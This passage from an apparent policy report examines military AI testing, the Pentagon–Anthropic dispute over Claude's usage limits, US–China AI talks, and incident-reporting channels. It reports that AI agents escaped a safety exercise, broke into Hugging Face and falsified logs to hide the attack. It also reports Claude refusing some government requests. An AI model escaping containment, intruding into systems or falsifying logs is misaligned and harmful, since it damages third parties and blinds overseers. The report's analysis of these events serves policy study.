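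For international cooperation to help, a foreign finding has to reach the right programme manager. If two American offices don't reliably hear about each other's faults, a warning from Oslo may not get past the liaison officer who received it.

NSPM-11 could improve matters. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and it requires officials to plan a test range for national security uses. It also defines reliability well, as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". A shared method would at least give allies one document to compare with their own.

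### Pressure to approve

The same memorandum tells agencies to make the most advanced commercial models widely available "without delay". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, went further in a January speech at SpaceX. He said military AI would be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model does what its users intend. Supporters of cooperation worry that fear of rivals leads states to field half-tested systems, and Hegseth cited that fear as a reason to accept imperfect ones.

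Hegseth put this attitude into practice in a memo on defences against drones, signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, approving officials must count delay as a risk and give temporary approval when testing suggests that the danger is low or manageable. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

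There is a good case for this, because a drone attack on a base can kill people while an official waits for a perfect test. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo does not permit anyone to break the law or compromise safety, and a material change that creates a new risk still requires a new safety review. But refusing now takes more work than approving, which gives busy officials a reason to approve.

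The memo also requires officials to use results that another American service, command or federal agency has already obtained. Supporters of cooperation want this kind of sharing, and the department could extend it to allies by adding a few words to the memo. But if officials always accept the first result, no second laboratory will check it.

Fast-track programmes get less independent oversight than traditional ones. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's operational test office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one such route. GAO separately found that the Pentagon's testing policies did not fully follow good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly as a design develops. The Pentagon could in principle field systems quickly and test them well, but it doesn't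 yet do both everywhere.

The Pentagon is also changing how it organises testing. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. One of the project's offices handles technology development and developmental testing, while a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A team that both tests and deploys drones will have useful knowledge of how soldiers use them, but it may be reluctant to fail a drone that it has promised to deploy. Vincent (2026) reported in December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the project's leaders are setting deadlines for the new command, so an ally that wants its findings heard may soon have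 to find new contacts.

### What is known about Britain and China

The British defence ministry's main rulebook for managing AI is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, from November 2024. It requires the main defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Reliability is one of the five principles in the ministry's 2022 AI policy. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires Britain to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.

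These documents show who is supposed to ask questions about a model, but not how often the answers have stopped a model from being used. They are good evidence that Britain has somewhere to send an ally's finding, but they show little about what happens to it next.

China also has a formal process. Its regulations on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022, and state media described a sequence of performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service. As described, this is much like the American process. China has joined the protocol that requires legal reviews of new weapons. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it called autonomous weapons unacceptable if, among other things, nobody could stop them once they had started.

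Some Chinese specialists doubt that their armed forces test AI well enough. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts who listed testing and evaluation among the country's difficulties. These experts may be well informed, but they were writing about general problems, and some may have wanted funding for their own field. Outsiders can't learn from regulations or journal articles whether a Chinese tester has ever rejected an AI system that a senior commander wanted.

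### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also refuse to let a military use its model in a particular role. Anthropic tried this under a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons.

Anthropic argued for its weapons restriction on the grounds that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a human, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Its objection to surveillance was mainly about privacy.

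The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It insisted that a private company should not dictate how the military uses technology it has bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Officials also had their own complaint about reliability, arguing that commanders couldn't be sure the model would do a lawful job when they needed it. PJ Media reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence.

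Anthropic worried that a model would attack the wrong target, while the department worried that a model would refuse to work. Both are failures of reliability, and fixing one can worsen the other, since a model that refuses more requests will also refuse more legitimate ones. The contract's two restrictions differed from unexpected refusals because commanders knew about them beforehand and could plan around them.

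After negotiations failed, Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the dispute went to two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces the label |
| 3 March | Hegseth issues his formal decision |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks the government's measures |
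| 27 August | Lin rules mostly for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The federal appeals court in Washington rules 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to hear that case again |
| 18 November | The government opposes the request |

Lin considered a law that had been used to label companies as risks mainly because of foreign adversaries. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond. Mondaq reports that she also wrote that the department's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works". Anthropic won four of its five claims.

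The appeals court considered a different law, with a broader definition of risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the military considered necessary and permitted. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched the meaning of "manipulate".

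Anthropic says in its petition that this ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons later, and that punishing a company for its safeguards would discourage others from having any (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied that the case raises no broad legal question for the full court to settle (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

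The request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considers a rehearing likely because the same court has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Lin's ruling on the other label also stands.

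The dispute was about who may decide whether current models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and neither court ruled on whether they are. For now, the department makes that decision in the United States. If one supplier refuses to provide a model for a particular role, the department can look for another supplier. A company's refusal is therefore a weak safeguard unless its competitors also refuse or the department's own testers reach the same conclusion.

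Under NSPM-11, no company may be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The department's wish for this control is reasonable, partly because an unannounced update could make earlier test results out of date. But according to GAO, the January 2026 AI strategy also says that responsible AI should use models free from a supplier's usage rules if those rules might limit lawful military uses. A supplier that finds a dangerous fault can therefore warn the department and offer a repair, but it will have trouble insisting that nobody use the model in the meantime.

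### Has a test ever stopped a military AI system?

Clear public examples of a test failure delaying a military system are scarce. In the closest one, reported by Reuters in August 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled during a US Navy test off California and another ran into it. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the boats' control software. But Reuters relied partly on unnamed sources, and the pause affected one company's contract rather than the whole programme.

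The Army's Next Generation Command and Control is a system for sharing battlefield data. According to The Washington Times (2026), Congress withheld half of its further funding until the Pentagon explained how it would spend the money and showed with "high assurance" that the system was secure. Neither condition required evidence that an AI model gave the right answers.

Neither account shows any sign that foreign research played a part, so neither supports the claim that cooperation changes fielding decisions. They don't refute it either, because ministries seldom announce that they have rejected a weapon, and when engineers find and fix a fault early, there is no rejection to announce. If a programme manager read about the buses and added snow to the test data, cooperation would have worked without anyone outside the programme knowing.

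### What a shared finding would have to change

An official who must choose between fielding a model now and testing it further has to compare two costs. Further testing is worthwhile when

p × L > D,

where p is the chance of a serious failure that the extra testing would prevent, L is the loss from such a failure, and D is the cost of the delay.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is 100 and D is 5, so the official should wait only if p is above 5 percent. If a joint trial raises the estimate of p from 1 to 4 percent, it has found a serious problem, but the official should still field the model. The official should wait if the trial raises the estimate to 8 percent.

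Cooperation can also change the decision by reducing D, the harm from delay, either by making testing quicker or by providing evidence that a rival is testing too. If D fell from 5 to 2, a 4 percent risk would be enough to justify waiting. If delay is harmful because drones are already attacking a base, however, only quicker testing helps.

This calculation assumes that the official wants to get the answer right and will not suffer for saying no. An official who must defend every refusal in writing, and whose superiors have called slowness the greater danger, may demand a much higher p. Excellent evidence from a joint research programme would then have less effect than it should.

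Allies could make a bad trial result harder to ignore by agreeing beforehand how each country will respond to one. For example, they might promise to send a model back for more testing if its failure rate exceeds an agreed limit, unless a named official signs a waiver. Each country would still make its own decision, but an official would have to take responsibility for ignoring the result.

A similar promise from a rival would be harder to trust. The United States could give China a test that exposed a fault in one type of early warning software, and Chinese testers might use it to reject a bad system. Unless China told them, American officials would not know whether the test had prevented a false alarm or had never been used.

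## The talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

In 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they still have no working arrangement for telling each other about faults in AI systems. Neither government has announced any joint research. The closest their public statements come to shared safety research is US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's expectation that the two sides will compare how they test models before release.

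### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the two governments decided to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest.

The delegations seem to have come with different aims. The United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. A discussion of how models fail needs engineers on both sides. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate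 talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risk.

Wang Yi, China's senior foreign policy official, met Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, in August 2024. The Chinese account of the meeting pointed to a second round of intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but that round never took place. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks on the subject.

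The United States and China agreed on one sentence in this period. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by War on the Rocks. Neither government had said it wanted to give this decision to a machine, so the promise required little of them. It also covers only the decision itself. A state could keep the promise while its president relied on an untested model to detect incoming missiles.

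### The agents that gave the talks a subject

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI. By July, Reuters had reported that Bessent would lead the American side at talks in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to settle basic terms at most, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

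That same month, agents built on OpenAI's models left a safety exercise they should have stayed inside and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 agents joined the attack and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored them worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

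The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Hugging Face is an American company, and Australia is an American ally. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports Christopher LaRoche's argument, made in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that if the agents had entered a Chinese power company's network instead, it is unclear how Washington would have convinced Beijing that no attack was under way. The two presidents had already agreed to the dialogue in May, but the incidents gave it something definite to discuss. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* describes how the incidents reached the agenda of the September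 summit.

### What the two governments agreed in September

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first round in New York in September 2026, during trade talks. American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the plan included an emergency hotline and that the two sides wanted to agree on risks including runaway agents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

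Xi then met Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" and could work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and that AI must stay under human control.

The governments published the terms at the end of the visit. The table compares what each side stated then and at the later meetings.

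| Date in 2026 | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Late September, Washington | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| 2–3 November, defence working group | Discussion of extra channels for managing crises, with no details of any agreement | An earlier promise, from 26 September, to finish preparing a memorandum on crisis communication |
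| 19 November, Shenzhen | Bessent's spoken claim, a day later, of an agreement on humans in military decisions | More communication on AI safety risks, and AI always under human control |

The September texts match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". The difference hardly matters in itself, but governments that describe their subject differently may find it harder to agree on what an incident is. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the American announcement gave no starting date for the channel.

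### The defence working group

At the September summit, the two countries also promised to speed up work on military crisis communication, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. A working group of defence officials met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei represented the Chinese armed forces. They discussed how to exchange information quickly in a crisis, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

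Nothing in that report suggests that they discussed AI. The officers who discuss military accidents have apparently left AI out, and the officials who do discuss it mostly come from economic ministries. If that division continues, a fault in a targeting tool or an early warning system may not clearly belong on either group's agenda.

### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article doesn't mention military decisions.

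US Treasury Secretary Bessent went much further on American television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but the claim that the two leaders agreed on military decisions comes from the American side.

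He also described the agreement in two ways that differ in scope. One version applied to any military decision, which would include an order for spare parts. The other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which might cover only the order to begin. Most targeting decisions would fall under the first version but might not fall under the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

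The narrower version may require no change from the United States. Directive 3000.09 lets American forces field weapons that choose their own targets once senior officials approve them, and a commander who sends out a swarm of such drones is involved in launching the operation. The broader version seems to conflict with the directive.

Even full human involvement would not make a model reliable. People were involved at every stage of the false report about the Chinese ship, and armed troops still prepared to board. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless their governments define which decisions must stay with people. He added that the Chinese armed forces want AI partly to decide faster than their enemies. Even when involved, an officer with two minutes to check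 a recommendation may contribute very little to the decision.

### The November round and Bessent's plan for testing

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. Officials were preparing it through the channels used for the trade talks. It is unclear whether the two teams met that day and, if so, what they agreed.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", which was the most interesting item for the reliability of AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command.

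Exchanging testing practices would involve less cooperation than the joint tests that friendly governments have run, in which several laboratories tested the same model and worked out why their scores differed. Each side might only describe its own procedures, which Bucknall and colleagues would class as coordination. This would also carry little risk, because describing good testing doesn't require access to anyone's model.

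The exchange's value would depend on how much it added to what each side can already read. The international network's guide to automated testing is public, so Chinese officials don't need a meeting to learn that testers should check automatic graders against human graders. They could learn more from hearing which American tests had missed a fault that appeared after release, or how bad a test result had to be before a company delayed a model's release.

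Containing agents during tests would be a good first topic. The Hugging Face break-in happened because a safety exercise was poorly contained, and Chinese laboratories that test agents face the same problem. Each side could explain how it cuts a test off from the internet and checks that the barrier is holding. This would reveal little about the agents' abilities, but engineers would have to withhold details of any weakness they hadn't yet fixed.

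Neither government is well organised for such an exchange. In the United States, developers submit models for government review voluntarily, and the criteria for the reviews are not public, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. In the same report, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese officials have expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. American officials can describe what companies have agreed to do, but can't promise that every company will do it. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks next cover what a developer must do before it releases a system.

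Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and authorise action. The American institute that tests models belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls on chips. A Chinese expert invited to discuss test methods with the institute's staff might reasonably wonder whether the department would use the answers to test models or to write export controls.

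The plan concerns commercial models, but it could still matter to armed forces because they buy some of the same models. A fault that a developer finds and repairs before release never reaches a military user. Each country would still do its own tests for particular roles, such as telling a decoy from a missile launcher. Better methods could also make testing quicker, but they would not let either government verify that the other was using them.

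### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and gets into a Chinese hospital's network. For the channel to help, the company has to notice and tell its government, an American official has to decide the event is serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing has to receive the message, understand it and answer. The two governments have not publicly defined any of these steps. The proposals in the table come from outside experts and a Chinese commentary.

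| Part of the channel | Question to settle | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which kinds of event count? | An agent enters computers in either country without permission |
| Threshold | How serious must the event be? | Serious physical or economic harm, such as the closure of a hospital |
| Staff | Who sends and receives messages? | Technical staff at existing safety institutes or new regulators |
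| Company reporting | How does the government find out? | National rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents |
| Reply | What must follow, and how soon? | Deadlines, a list of facts to share, and consequences for silence |

Triolo suggested the trigger, staff and reporting rules in comments to VOA, and Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested the threshold. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would distinguish accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both countries' leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command.

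The demand for deadlines and consequences comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. In its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, people close to the Chinese negotiators say time was short in September and both sides had left the specific questions for November. The account also calls for the two countries to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. Stephen Wu, an investor, told the news agency AFP that an incident could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or even a market crash.

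The proposals' definitions matter because they would probably exclude the false report about the Chinese ship. No agent entered anyone's computers, the boarding party never boarded the ship, and the analyst was neither doing AI research nor attacking anyone. Yet the episode could have led to a clash at sea, and a channel that excludes such cases would leave out much of what can go wrong when armed forces use AI.

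A message also has to be believable. An attacker could claim to have had an accident, so the receiver needs some reason to think that an attacker would not have sent the same message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials trace the hospital intrusion to American computers and think there is a 30 percent chance that it was deliberate. If it was an accident, there is a 90 percent chance that the Americans send a detailed notice within a day, listing the machines the agent used and how it got in. If it was an attack, there is only a 30 percent chance, because those details would help the hospital to stop it. When the notice arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

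(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5 percent.

A vague apology would leave the estimate at 30 percent if an attacker were just as likely to send one as an honest sender. The details make the message convincing because revealing them would hurt an attacker. Revealing them can also hurt an honest sender, since they may expose weaknesses in an American product. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

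If no notice arrives within the day, the estimate rises from 30 to 75 percent. Once officials expect to be told about accidents, silence looks suspicious, which would be dangerous if the company hadn't noticed that its agent had escaped. OpenAI took about a week to notice such an escape in July. A fast line between governments is therefore of limited use unless companies detect and report accidents quickly. It would also help if the receiving country could ask first, and if the other side had to answer even when it knew nothing yet.

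The channel might eventually help with reliability as well as with crises. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without notices there will be no record of cases from which to learn how failures develop. Reporting only that a failure was an accident would calm people down. To learn from the failure, the two sides would also need to share what caused it and how engineers fixed it, in a form that both could compare.

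### What the Cold War agreements could and could not do

War on the Rocks classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what either side may build. The United States and the Soviet Union tried several such measures, two of which are useful comparisons.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their leaders communicated. American leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments added centres for exchanging notices about nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises. Barack Obama used the line in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The arrangement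 outlived the Soviet Union and came to cover dangers that nobody had in mind in 1963. This is a fair argument for starting an AI channel before every definition is perfect.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 did more to prevent accidents than a hotline, which governments can use only to explain an accident after it happens, because the agreement changed how crews behaved. Before it, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, signal what they were about to do, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review the incidents that still happened.

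A hotline could not stop a government that wanted an incident. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow objected to their passing through waters it claimed. The American captains knew without a hotline that the collisions were intentional.

An agreement of this type for AI agents might require developers to label the traffic of any agent under test, so that the operators of a foreign network could recognise it and know whom to call. Technicians from both countries could meet each year to study the cases. Agents that falsify logs, as the Hugging Face agents did, might also remove the label. The yearly meeting may be the better idea to copy, because it would bring together people who understand the systems, which the Geneva talks failed to do.

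States can also abandon such measures easily. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. China suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022 to show its anger at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. An accident near Taiwan would have been most dangerous at that time. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023, but they used it little. An AI channel run by technicians might survive such a dispute if neither leader thought it prominent enough to be worth suspending.

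War on the Rocks adds that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Even so, a state that stops following an agreed practice gives the other side some warning that its intentions may have changed.

### The unofficial talks

Experts from the two countries kept meeting throughout the gap between the official talks of 2024 and 2026, in a Track II dialogue on AI in national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have led for seven years. Edelman, an American participant, said on a Brookings podcast that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust (Brookings (2026)). In his view, one of the main difficulties is the political relationship between the governments, which develops independently of what the experts agree.

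The experts and the officials have similar ideas. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, where Xiao is deputy director, warns that rivals who already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-related cyber incident for deliberate escalation. The incident channel is meant to address this danger. Security experts from both countries have also proposed a hotline for military AI incidents.

That doesn't prove that the experts persuaded anyone. American officials have known about hotlines since 1963 and could have thought of this one on their own after the summer's break-ins. The unofficial talks probably helped by ensuring that when the governments wanted to talk again, each country had people who knew the subject and whom to call on the other side. Yuyuan Tantian, which spoke to one of the main participants in the unofficial talks, found people in this field more hopeful than a few months earlier.

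### Reasons to doubt that much will follow

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad that held chips they couldn't buy. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures.

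Bessent says that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that keeping a human in military decisions has nothing to do with competition. He has a point, since the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still kept the hotline. But a hotline needs very little goodwill, while engineers need more to describe honestly how their tests failed. Their governments may not permit this while they are fighting over the chips that run the tests.

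Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. This would rule out an international body with the power to stop the release of an AI model. The two countries could still exchange test methods, as long as no company had to adopt them.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, although he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for the president to approve talks. The experts VOA interviewed expected the two powers to discuss notifying each other of incidents, but not technological cooperation. Zhu Feng of Nanjing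 University said of the Shenzhen meeting that "we need not harbour excessive illusions", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

The September agreement also has no means of verification. This matters less for the incident channel than for Bessent's understanding about military decisions. A hospital can check an American notice against its own computer records, but nobody outside an army can tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation for ten minutes or approved it without reading it.

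Espionage could end the talks, as it helped to end the exchanges between the nuclear laboratories. Allegations of Chinese spying connected with Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, appeared shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign ministry called them groundless, and Bessent said they did not come up between the presidents. In the nuclear case, Congress, not the president, made suspicion of spying a reason to stop the exchanges, and a new Congress takes office in January 2027.

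Some specialists have modest hopes for the talks. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that the most realistic aim is for each country to explain which risks worry it and what it can do about them at home. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, in Miami. A published definition of an incident, or the name of the office in each country that will answer the other, would be better evidence of progress than another promise to keep AI under human control.

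## Multilateral declarations and shared research agendas

Governments other than Washington and Beijing have also made promises about military AI. Since 2023, dozens of states have endorsed declarations that armed forces should test AI before they use it. Governments have also backed scientific reviews and research agendas on AI safety, mostly with civilian AI in mind. A declaration can commit a defence ministry to testing without giving it better tests. Those can come from a research agenda, but the ministry may not have promised to use them.

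### The American declaration

In February 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a list of ten voluntary measures, several of which concern reliability. Under these measures, military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and its safety, security and effectiveness should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within those uses and throughout its life. (Assurance means gathering evidence that a system will do what it should.) If a system keeps learning after deployment, its owners should check that its critical safety features still work. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

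The most valuable part is probably the link between testing and a defined use. An army that has tested a chatbot for summarising supply reports cannot claim to have tested it for judging what a foreign ship is carrying. But each state decides for itself what "appropriate and rigorous" means. Nobody set a maximum failure rate, and the records need only be open to a state's own defence staff, so no outsider can check them.

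Vergun reports in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. They included most of the leading American allies, but the South China Morning Post noted that China was absent. The endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups, including one on assurance. They also promised to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. Comparing what each state publishes would be an easy way to find out whether the promise has changed anything, although a state with poor tests can withhold most of its information by deciding that it is not appropriate to publish.

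### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the "Call to Action" at the first summit in The Hague in 2023, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. In Seoul the next year, more than 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". The United States was one of them, but China was among roughly 30 countries that sent a government representative and did not endorse it, according to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*.

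The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its "Pathways to Action", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report. By July, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 signatories, which did not include the United States or China. Britain and Australia signed, so two of the three AUKUS partners have endorsed commitments on testing that the United States has not.

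The document is more specific about testing than the American declaration. Signatories should write testing into their policies, doctrine and purchasing, and tie each system to the uses "for which they have been tested and validated" (REAIM). They should assess risks before deployment, repeat the assessment as conditions change, and keep records that include incident reports and lessons learned. They also recognise that AI may improve faster than the methods for checking it.

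The passage on sharing is weaker. It recommends that states exchange information about their policies, oversight and methods for assessing risk, "where consistent with national security", but it does not mention test results. A ministry could therefore follow the advice fully without telling another ministry that its detector had mistaken a bus for an armoured vehicle.

Unlike most documents on military AI, this document also covers research. It calls for governments to work with companies and universities on foundational research into AI security and reliability, including interpretability and robustness, but it names no budget, laboratory or deadline. An independent commission created by the first summit had recommended a central network of experts to spread knowledge and a permanent forum for dialogue. RSIS notes that the final text left out both. The network could have shared research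 findings with ministries that can't afford many specialists.

The summits have led to some practical work. Before the A Coruña summit, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran a tabletop exercise on buying military AI and gathering evidence that it works. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) compares the kinds of assurance that participants from different regions thought most important for different military capabilities. The comparison could help allies write compatible requirements, but participants in a tabletop exercise discuss a system without running it.

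Signatories also face pressure to buy AI faster. A panel at the opening of the A Coruña summit recommended shortening military procurement, according to a commentary in Just Security. The commentary's objection is that procurement is slow partly because engineers need time to verify that equipment works. A government that endorsed the summit's text and followed the panel's advice might have to drop some of the tests it had promised.

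A fourth summit is uncertain. RSIS argues that any future meeting should focus on putting safeguards into practice, since three summits have already produced three documents.

### Resolutions at the United Nations

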